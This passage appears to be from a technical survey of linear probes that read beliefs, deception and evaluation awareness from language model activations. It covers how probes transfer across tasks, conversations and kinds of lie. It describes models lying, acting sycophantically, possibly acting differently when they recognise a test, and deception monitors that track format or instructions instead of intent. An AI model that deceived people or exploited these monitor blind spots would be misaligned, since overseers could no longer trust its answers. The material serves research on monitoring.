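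That is a reasonable aim for a monitor, but it means the probe is again trained to detect truth. The assistant answers all the remaining questions correctly, so the answers that contradict its beliefs are the same ones that are false. The probe that did best in these tests is essentially a truth probe with better training data. Finding a direction for the intention to deceive would require pairs in which the same false answer is deceptive in one case but not in the other, for example because the user asked for fiction.

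### Whether the model takes itself to be under test

Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, but these predictions may be wrong if the model can recognise a test and act differently. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates tests from ordinary use, using 16 text pairs from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. The two texts in each pair contain the same task, but one says, for example, "You are talking to a real user" and the other says "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The direction is the average difference between their activations at the last token.

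The researchers then applied it to prompts from outside the pairs, 100 questions from the honesty benchmark MASK and 100 real user messages from the WildChat collection. In all six models (7 to 49 billion parameters), the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed close to 0.5. This is a good result for so few pairs, but it was not consistent. The AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the two Olmo models. In Nemotron3-49B, the last token was informative only in the earliest layers. When the researchers averaged the scores over all tokens in that model, the middle layers separated the prompts again but ranked them the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.3, although the same sign had worked for two other benchmarks.

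The probe's scores also had little relation to what the models wrote. Another model judged 3,000 responses from each model for signs that it thought it was being tested, and found none in at least 93.9% of them. The correlation between these judgements and the probe's scores never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than with a random direction. In three of the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered, pushing activations towards the evaluation side made the responses mention tests more. The largest increase, in Qwen3-8B, was about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence whether a model talks about tests, but the model may not rely on it without steering. The increase might also come just from pushing activations towards the word "evaluator".

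A further problem is that test questions look different from ordinary messages. They are often multiple-choice questions in a rigid layout, while users write more freely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by crossing the origin of a prompt with its format. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four sets of prompts:

- questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K in their usual format
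- opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark made of everyday dialogues
- first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot
- ShareGPT messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, without any mention of a test

One probe learned from the standard training data, which contrasts benchmark questions with ordinary user messages. A second probe learned from all four sets, so format no longer predicted the label. Both used logistic regression on the last token's activation. The table shows the share of each set that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

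| Prompts | Origin | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT, rewritten | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified the texts almost entirely by format. It labeled 94.5% of the rewritten user messages as evaluation and none of the MuTual lines. The results were nearly the same at the other layers reported, where it misclassified between 94.3% and 94.6% of the rewritten messages.

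Devbunova also ruled out several simpler explanations. Benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for user messages, so Devbunova trained the standard probe on a sample with matching lengths. When user messages were rewritten in an academic tone without changing their layout, the probe still classified almost all of them as ordinary use. Some rewritten questions had accidentally included an answer. Removing the answers raised the error rate from 55–70% to about 94%, so the answers had been hiding the effect of format rather than causing it.

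This is strong evidence against training probes on the standard data, at least for this model. The evidence that the second probe found something better is weaker. Its test prompts came from the same four sets as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the sets. A probe for the general idea of a test should have classified few MuTual lines as evaluation, since each is the opening line of an everyday dialogue and gives a model hardly any reason to think it is being tested. This probe classified all of them as evaluation. It also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluation, when it should have classified most of them that way.

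The format problem affects Heidari and colleagues less because the members of each of their pairs match in style, length and topic. But their AUROC comes from comparing benchmark questions with user messages, which differ in all three. Scoring the 16-pair direction on Devbunova's four sets would show how much of the result depends on format. It wouldn't show what the model believes about its situation, because the origin of each prompt is recorded but nobody has an independent record of whether the model noticed it.

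### What somebody else believes

Stories provide a cleaner way to separate two features that usually go together. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker replaces it with almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap and in the other she doesn't. Each story ends with a statement about what is in the pitcher:

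| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Noor's belief depends on both whether she sees the swap and which milk is involved. As in the grid of statements about Paris, no single word predicts the label, including "almond" and the "not" in "does not see". A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already combined the two pieces of information.

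The researchers kept the linear probe and the true and false statements, but they labeled each statement for whether it was true in the story and whether Noor believed it. Both properties divide the statements equally well, so a method without labels couldn't be relied on to find Noor's belief rather than truth. They fitted a separate logistic regression to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The probes on many heads predicted whether a statement was true in the story. Most did no better than guessing on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers reached more than 80% accuracy.

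Steering gave some evidence that the model uses this information. Without steering, Mistral inferred the character's belief correctly in both versions of a story only 31% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction for false statements that the character believes, this rose to 58%. Random directions gave 32%, and the direction for the character's belief alone gave 29%. Part of the gain may come from pushing the model towards attributing mistaken beliefs in general, since accuracy fell from 95% to 85% on stories where the character sees what happens.

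*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the probing on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, using the residual stream instead of individual heads. The probes easily predicted what was true in the story, with 95% accuracy even on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. They were less accurate on the character's belief, reaching about 80% on Llama-2-13B and 60% on Pythia-12B. Chat training raised accuracy substantially for smaller models, by up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B.

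Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels, but this doesn't show that the probes found a belief. The 95% result for such a small model suggests that identifying the true statement in these stories may not require much understanding. In the story about Noor, for instance, the true statement is always the one that names the milk introduced last. The probes for the character's belief have no such shortcut, so their success is stronger evidence, even though their accuracy is lower.

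Those probes were also fragile. Adding ten random tokens before the statement generally made them less accurate, as did adding a statement from a different story. Saying that the statement referred to the end of the story didn't help, even though some statements are true at the beginning and false at the end. Only spelling out the character's initial belief improved accuracy. The probes for truth in the story were far more stable, with accuracy staying around 95% even with the misleading extra statement. Bortoletto and colleagues can't say for certain whether the additions change the model's representation or only how the probe reads it, and the same uncertainty applies to the random letters that Schouten and colleagues put before their hypotheses.

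### When the design carries over

The design carries over best when three conditions hold: the property has two clear values, a small change to the input switches between them without changing much else, and something other than the model's output settles which value is correct. The targets differ considerably on all three:

| Target | Two clear values? | Can they be switched cleanly? | What settles the right value? | What the score most plausibly tracks |
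|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Often | Negation works, but truth usually changes too | People's judgement | Whether the statement is acceptable or true |
| Text quality | Yes, when comparing two texts | Yes, one answer token changes | Human ratings | Which text is better |
| Rankings | Yes, for any two items | Yes, in the version with "Yes" and "No" | Facts for some lists, opinion for others | The items' order |
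| Deception | No, it depends on belief and intention | Only by changing the instruction or the answer | The model's other answers, at best | The instruction, or whether the answer is true |
| Being under test | Yes for a prompt's origin, less so for the model's view of it | In matched pairs, but not between benchmarks and chats | The prompt's source, but nothing for the model's view | What the prompt says or looks like |
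| A character's belief | Yes | Yes, by changing a few words | The story | What the character believes |

Text quality, factual rankings and a character's belief meet the conditions most fully. In all three, the probe scores a claim that could be wrong, such as "Choice 1 is more coherent" or "Canada is larger than China". We can therefore ask whether the model has a belief about the text or the countries, and the tests of coherence and use described earlier still apply. The probes for Noor's belief read the model's representation of someone else's belief, while what the model itself accepts is closer to the other label, which is whether the claim is true in the story. Harmfulness probes also score claims, but it is unclear whether they track anything besides truth.

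The usual probes for deception and for being under test differ from belief probes. A direction that detects an instruction to lie or a multiple-choice layout represents a feature of the text, not whether the model believes a claim. That may be enough for a monitor if the feature is also present in the cases the monitor has to catch. But the name "evaluation awareness" implies that the model represents its situation as a test.

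Question pairs would come closer to testing that. A researcher could end each prompt with "Is this conversation part of a test?", followed by "Yes" or "No", and use prompts of both origins in both formats. Some prompts would have to contain real evidence about their origin, since an opening line from MuTual doesn't contain enough to do better than guess. If the probe's score then followed the evidence and not the format, the researcher could reasonably conclude that the model has some belief about being under test. For deception, the question could be whether the previous answer was an attempt to mislead. The correct answers would be hard to find, since the instruction to lie supplies them only for lies the model was told to tell.

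## Applying a fitted probe to a new domain or property

Fitting a probe for each new property takes new contrast pairs and labels, and sometimes nobody can supply the labels. Researchers therefore also test whether an existing probe works on a new domain or property without refitting.

### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix collects many of these tests. To build one, a researcher splits each dataset into a part for fitting and a part for testing, fits one probe per dataset, and applies every probe to every test part. Here is one with invented AUROCs:

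| Fitted on | Tested on cities | Tested on plants | Tested on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Plants | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Sums | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The other two | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The diagonal (0.99, 0.98 and 0.97) shows how well a linear probe does on each dataset when trained on examples of the same kind. If a dataset's diagonal figure were low, poor results in the rest of its column would be weak evidence about transfer, since even a probe trained on that kind of data would struggle.

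A probe can fail in different ways on a domain it wasn't trained on. The cities probe has an AUROC of 0.55 on sums, so its scores barely separate correct sums from incorrect ones. The plants probe has an AUROC of 0.08, so it separates them well but usually scores the incorrect sums higher.

The row for all three datasets shows only that one direction can work for all three. It doesn't test transfer, because that probe was fitted on examples from every dataset it is tested on. The last row better indicates how a probe would do on a fourth dataset, because each result comes from a probe fitted on the two datasets other than the one in the column.

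A joint probe may do well on all its datasets without having found anything they share. Suppose truth moves activations along (1, 0) for statements about cities and along (0, 1) for sums, and neither kind of statement varies along the other's axis. A probe with the direction (1, 1) would classify both perfectly by adding two unrelated signals. On a dataset where truth lay along a third axis, it would do no better than chance.

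### One truth direction or many

Marks and Tegmark found that directions fitted on statements about cities also worked on other topics, and could change how a model labelled Spanish vocabulary. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* fitted probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". Every probe beat chance on every topic, although the results for "or" were weaker on three topics. The individual facts in the compound statements had also appeared in the fitting data, so the test covered new logical forms but no new facts. The paper reports that the probes also worked on question answering, including TriviaQA questions with answers written by the model.

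Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets and used another model to judge which answers were correct. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the end of the answers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes for three factual recall datasets worked on each other's datasets, but probes for biology questions and mathematical problems did not transfer well.

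The researchers also tried several ways to improve transfer. Probes fitted on six of the datasets together did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on it directly. The best weighted combination of the six separate probes also did substantially worse, even though they chose its weights using labels from the seventh dataset. A classifier that routed each answer to some of 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe fitted on the same six datasets.

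These failures can let through more wrong answers than intended. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. The default threshold accepted an average of 34%, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of tests. The most cautious method they tried reduced the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of correct answers, compared with 52% at the default threshold.

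Their geometric evidence is less convincing. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. But the activations have 3,584 coordinates, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a value of 0.4 would be a considerable overlap. They also fitted sparse probes, which each use only a few coordinates, and found that the probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their coordinates. But when several coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe may pick any one of them, so two probes can use different coordinates to detect the same thing.

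A probe fitted on all seven datasets did nearly as well as the seven separate probes, and about as well as a probe made by adding their directions together. Azizian and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions are orthogonal, since they would expect overlapping directions to interfere when added. But adding seven copies of the same direction would leave it unchanged, so the result fits a shared direction and a sum of separate ones equally well. The drop on unseen datasets is much better evidence for their view.

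### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

Marks and Tegmark labeled the statements they gave the model as true or false, while Azizian and colleagues labeled the model's own answers as correct or incorrect. If a model believes its own wrong answer, a perfect belief probe would score that answer as true even though its label is "incorrect".

To predict a model's errors, a probe has to detect signs of uncertainty or error in the model's activations, and those signs could easily depend on the task. When a model invents the date of an obscure battle, its activations may reflect how unfamiliar the battle is. That signal may be absent when the model drops a digit in a long calculation with familiar numbers. Probes for correctness could therefore fail to transfer between tasks even if the model has a single truth direction.

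The results on TriviaQA suggest that a probe fitted on given statements can also provide some information about a model's own answers. But both TriviaQA and the statements mostly test factual recall, and Azizian and colleagues also found good transfer between datasets of that kind. The results therefore don't resolve the disagreement about transfer, which is greatest for mathematics and other tasks that require reasoning.

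Different labels can't explain every failure either. Even when researchers supplied all the statements, probes have ranked false negated statements above true ones and have needed later layers for sums than for facts about cities. The evidence so far suggests that many factual statements share a direction, at least in capable models, but gives little reason to expect that direction to cover every way an answer can be wrong.

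### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that a model has some directions that track truth in almost every domain, some that work for a few domains, and some that work for only one. On this view, a probe fitted on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so it may fail in other domains even if a more general direction exists.

To test this, the researchers wrote or adapted statements of five kinds and built two datasets of lies:

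| Dataset | True or honest | False or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | The model calls a wrong action wrong | The model calls a wrong action not wrong |
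| Sycophantic lying | The user suggests the model's original answer, and the model gives it | The user suggests a different answer, and the model switches to it |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The model, told to play a dishonest person, says something false | The model, told to play a dishonest person, says something true |

For the sycophancy data, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU with no other context and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. Llama-3.3-70B gave up its original answer only 8.5% of the time. The honest examples used the same question and biography, but the user favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both the sycophantic and honest examples, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

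The main experiments used logistic regression at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new data of the kind it was trained on. The probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's data. For instance, the definitional probe reached 0.99 on empirical statements. They transferred to some of the existing deception tests, which cover insider trading, role-play and deliberately poor performance, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on both new datasets of lies.

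In the expectation-inverted data, a true statement counts as a lie because the user has asked for false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked honesty in this unusual sense would have an AUROC near 1. The probes' AUROC of 0.55 suggests that the instruction disrupted their usual signal without reversing it. A probe fitted on these inverted labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, so reversing its sign would make it a mediocre truth probe.

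The labels in the sycophancy data are not inverted in this way, so its result is more worrying for anyone who wants a lie detector. A probe for ordinary truth barely detects when the model switches to an answer it didn't originally give. One possible reason is that some of these "lies" are changes of mind, which a probe that read belief should score as true. An expert's opinion is evidence, and Llama-3.3-70B was more likely to switch when it had been less confident.

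Fitting one probe on all the datasets restored good performance on all of them, including both kinds of lie. The researchers conclude that a domain-general direction exists and that fitting on a single domain fails to find it. The result shows that one direction can classify all the datasets. But because the probe was fitted on examples of every kind of lie, that direction could be a sum of narrower signals, as in the example with cities and sums. The researchers also warn that a new kind of deception might evade even a broadly trained detector.

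### A cosine that takes the data into account

The ordinary cosine compares two directions without regard to the data. It was close to zero for most pairs of probes in the truthfulness study, even for some that transferred almost perfectly. The researchers therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / (√(*u*ᵀΣ*u*) √(*v*ᵀΣ*v*))

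Here *u* and *v* are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test dataset. If Σ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and that the directions are *u* = (1, 5) and *v* = (1, −5):

| | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the fraction | 1 × 1 + 5 × (−5) = −24 | 100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 5 × (−5) = 75 |
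| Bottom of the fraction | 1 + 25 = 26 | 100 + 25 = 125 |
| Result | −0.92 | 0.6 |

The Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so that correlation is 0.6. The scores are positively correlated because the first coordinate influences them much more than the second, and both probes give it a weight of the same sign. The ordinary cosine is close to −1 because the probes' weights on the second coordinate have opposite signs, and it ignores how little that coordinate varies.

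Language model activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. In the truthfulness study, the effective number of these directions was below 200, in a space with 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights along the remaining directions can be large and almost arbitrary without changing its scores much, but they still count fully towards its ordinary cosine similarity with another probe.

To predict how well a frozen probe would transfer, the researchers compared its direction with that of a probe fitted on the target dataset. In a linear fit, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two directions explained 98% of the variation in the frozen probe's AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

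Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later proved why the relationship is so close. Let *s* be the gap between the frozen probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the groups are equally large and their scores are normally distributed, then

AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the target dataset's own probe separates the two groups almost perfectly, its scores are nearly equivalent to the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine is then close to the correlation between the frozen probe's scores and the labels, which is

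*s*/√(4 + *s*²)

In the example, the cosine of 0.6 gives an *s* of 1.5 and an AUROC of about 0.86. Cosines of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 give AUROCs of 0.50, 0.67 and just under 1. AUROC is nearly linear in the cosine because both level off in similar ways as *s* grows.

Ying and colleagues found the same relationship in three models, at several layers, and for gender classification and general language tasks as well as truth. The *R*² was at least 0.93, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06. The relationship was weaker for difference of means (*R*² = 0.79), because that method doesn't generally find the direction that best separates the classes.

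The Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because computing it requires a probe fitted on labelled data from the target, and anyone with those labels could measure the AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest that an unsupervised method such as CCS might find the target direction without labels. The prediction could then be wrong if CCS found a different feature.

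The result also weakens one argument for separate truth directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on three benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Biology and TruthfulQA, in five models. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value. The paper concludes that different tasks use nearly independent subspaces, but probes with cosines this low could transfer very well or not at all. The cosines that Azizian and colleagues report are also inconclusive, although their poor results on unseen tasks don't depend on cosines.

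### Erasing and steering truth directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also looks for the narrower directions by deleting the broader ones. If *w* is a direction of length one, replacing each activation *h* with *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w* removes everything a probe could read along *w*. The researchers fitted a probe on all the domains, deleted its direction, fitted another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction had an accuracy of 85% on logical statements and 85% to 100% on the other domains. Later directions also worked across domains.

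They then deleted the general directions and others shared by several domains, and fitted probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. This is good evidence that models encode some information about truth that is useful in only one domain. It can't show that the information concerns truth in any interesting sense, because a quirk in how the false statements for that domain were written could produce the same result.

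In another experiment, the researchers erased whatever a linear probe could use to classify one kind of truth, then refitted probes on the other kinds. These probes still classified their own statements perfectly, but some stopped working on domains where they had previously done well, while continuing to work on others. A single direction shared by every kind of truth would not produce this pattern. When the researchers fitted a simple model of overlapping subspaces to the results, it put most weight on directions shared by three to six domains.

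Steering gave a less expected result. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction to the model's activations and measured the change in

log *P*(correct answer) − log *P*(wrong answer)

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. A change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 1.05, so even the helpful directions had very little effect. The effects were larger when the right answer was already much more likely than the wrong one, and minimal when the wrong answer was more likely.

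The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a combination of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect what the model writes. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring but would not be a representation the model relies on, so it would fail the use criterion for belief. However, the test used only factual questions, which favours directions from factual domains, and they note that the general direction also contains features related to sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one.

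Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, seems to affect how widely a probe works. Probes fitted on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The paper suggests that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. However, no experiment tested whether changing the geometry of the activations changes sycophancy. In two pairs of Qwen models, the gap appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights, so part of it may depend on the fitting method.

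### A preference probe that also detects truth

A frozen probe can also work on a property it wasn't fitted to detect. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one each model chose to do. From these choices they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, which is higher the more often the model prefers the task. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and they remained accurate on topics absent from the fitting data.

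The researchers next applied the probe to true and false statements that both models could reliably tell apart. They presented each statement either as something the model should say or as an answer it had already given. The average scores of true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations for Gemma and 1.27 for Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula above converts these gaps to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82, once the sign is set. Many people would call that a reasonable truth probe, although it was trained without truth labels.

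The probe's response to truth has at least two possible explanations. The models may represent good and bad in a general way that covers both attractive tasks and true statements. Or the probe may read only preference, and respond to truth only because a model trained to be helpful and honest prefers to say true things.

Other results support the view that the probe reads something close to preference. When Gemma was in its usual role, the probe scored its harmful responses lower than its harmless ones by an average of 4.52. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful responses higher by 1.15. A probe fitted to a separate text-embedding model scored harmful responses lower in both cases, so the wording of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal. When Gemma chose between two tasks, it picked the first from about 1% to 99% of the time, depending on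 whether the probe's direction was added to the first task's tokens and subtracted from the second's, or the reverse.

The evidence on truth is less clear. An instruction to lie reversed the difference in scores between true and false statements even for the probe on the text-embedding model. A similar reversal in the preference probe's scores could therefore reflect the text of the conversation rather than a change in the model's preference about what to say.

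### Moving between kinds of lie

Researchers usually train deception probes on models they have told to lie, but a monitor would have to detect lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* tests transfer in both directions between instructed and spontaneous lies on Llama-3.1-70B. For instructed lies, the prompt told the model to make something up or leave something out. For spontaneous lies, the prompt described a situation that gave the model an incentive to do so, and another model judged whether the response was deceptive.

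| Fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The probe fitted on spontaneous lies lost no performance when applied to instructed ones, but the reverse transfer was less successful. The figure of 0.918 is the best result from several choices of token, so it may be somewhat optimistic. One likely reason for the asymmetry is that a probe fitted on instructed lies can rely on the instruction, while one fitted on spontaneous lies has to use subtler signs that may also be present in instructed lies.

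Probes that also classified the type of lie transferred much worse. When fitted on instructed responses, they correctly classified 99.5% of honest responses but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, misclassifying most of the lies as honest. A respectable AUROC for distinguishing lies from honest responses therefore doesn't mean that a more detailed classifier will transfer.

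The directions for the two settings had ordinary cosines of about 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. Steering mostly showed the opposite asymmetry. On spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed fabrication direction raised the judge's average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. But for omission, the spontaneous direction was slightly stronger. These results come from one model and from scenarios that another model wrote.

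Transfer between topics and styles of deception can be far worse. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* compares lies about simple facts, lies in role-play, and answers from the MASK benchmark that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. These are the AUROCs for two sizes of Gemma 3:

| Fitted on | Facts, 4B | Role-play, 4B | MASK, 4B | Facts, 27B | Role-play, 27B | MASK, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
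| Facts | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Refitting the probes at the best layer for the target didn't help, and the paper concludes that different kinds of deception occupy disjoint regions of the activation space. Disjoint regions would explain the values near 0.5, but not those near 0.15 or 0.2. At 27B, the facts probe separates honest from deceptive MASK answers fairly well with its sign reversed, so both datasets must share some feature that accompanies deception in one and honesty in the other. The paper doesn't identify this feature, but one of its checks found that in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples about facts, the model had given the right answer despite its instructions. The facts probe detected these examples just as reliably as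 the actual lies, so it probably responds to the instruction rather than to lying.

The paper also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, partly because the component with the greatest variance gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This test is too strict, because ordinary logistic regression also uses a single direction and scored at least 0.998 on the same dataset. The poor transfer between datasets is better evidence that no single direction captures every kind of deception.

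More powerful probes may help a little. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) fitted small neural networks to detect lies in four language models and tested them on kinds of lie they had not seen. Adding parameters to the probe continued to help, but giving it access to more of the model's layers did not always improve the results. But Azizian and colleagues gained nothing from a more complex classifier when they predicted correct answers on unseen tasks.

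### When two properties overlap

When a probe also works on a second property, it is harder to say what it measures. Researchers usually name a probe after its training labels, so the probe from Gilg and colleagues is called a preference probe. If they had fitted the same direction on true and false statements and later found that it also predicted choices between tasks, they might have called it a truth probe.

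The overlap may do no harm on ordinary data, where the properties go together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that truth changes a probe's score by 2 and the model's wish to say something changes it by 3:

| | The model would like to say it | The model would rather not say it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| False | 0.5 | −2.5 |

If the test set contains only welcome truths and unwelcome falsehoods, the scores are 2.5 and −2.5, and the AUROC is 1. But a welcome falsehood scores 0.5 and an unwelcome truth scores −0.5, so the probe ranks the falsehood above the truth. Flattery and sycophancy produce these cases, which are among those where a truth probe would be most useful.

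A transfer matrix can expose this problem if it includes datasets on which the probe should fail. For a truth probe, such a dataset might contain only true statements, labeled by whether the model prefers to say them, with half in each class. An AUROC near 0.5 would show that the probe's scores don't depend on preference, at least in those examples. Researchers could also test a direction by steering the model along it. Steering along a pure preference direction should change which task the model chooses but not which statements it accepts as true.

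If a model prefers to say what it believes, an accurate measure of its preferences should rise with belief, so overlap between the two doesn't always count against a preference probe. But the probe can't provide independent evidence of what the model believes, because it would follow the model's preferences whenever they diverged from its beliefs.

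## Applying a fitted probe in a new context or to a changed model

A frozen probe can fail even on the property it was fitted for if the context or the model changes. A probe fitted on short, isolated statements might have to monitor a model forty messages into a conversation, a model playing a character, or next year's version of the model. The correct answers may be the same in all these cases, but the activations differ, and the model's beliefs may differ too.

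### Drift over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted truth probes to Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions, then tested them on new questions asked after a conversation. They took the activation at the answer word, once for "Yes" and once for "No", so each question had a score for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. The margin is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, summed over all questions.

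Suppose the probe scores "No" at 3 and "Yes" at −2 as answers to "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The question then adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 5, because the shift cancels. If the conversation instead changes the score for "No" to −1 and the score for "Yes" to 2, the question contributes −3, because the wrong answer now scores higher.

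In a deliberately crude first test, a user announced that it was opposite day, and the model then gave two absurd answers, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the absurd answers. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, and Qwen3 14B gave similar results. The truth probe may have been detecting which answer was appropriate to give, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a more robust probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling the answers by their actual truth in both cases.

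This probe failed too, in more natural conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On general science questions the margin stayed positive, but on questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly:

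| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled general questions in these same conversations, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failure. Gemma also didn't have to write the conversation for the probe to fail, since replaying someone else's script had about the same effect as talking to Gemma directly.

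It is harder to tell whether Gemma's beliefs changed. In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero. Science fiction stories had far less effect, even one in which a model named Gemma became conscious. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the direction follows the role the model is playing. That seems right, since something that reversed with every message would hardly count as a belief. But they tested few conversations and acknowledge that asking the question may itself change the role.

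CCS was even less reliable. Of 100 CCS probes, 70 classified general questions with at least 90% accuracy without a preceding conversation. After a conversation, many of these 70 did worse than chance even on general questions, and they were often at or below chance on questions about the conversation's topic.

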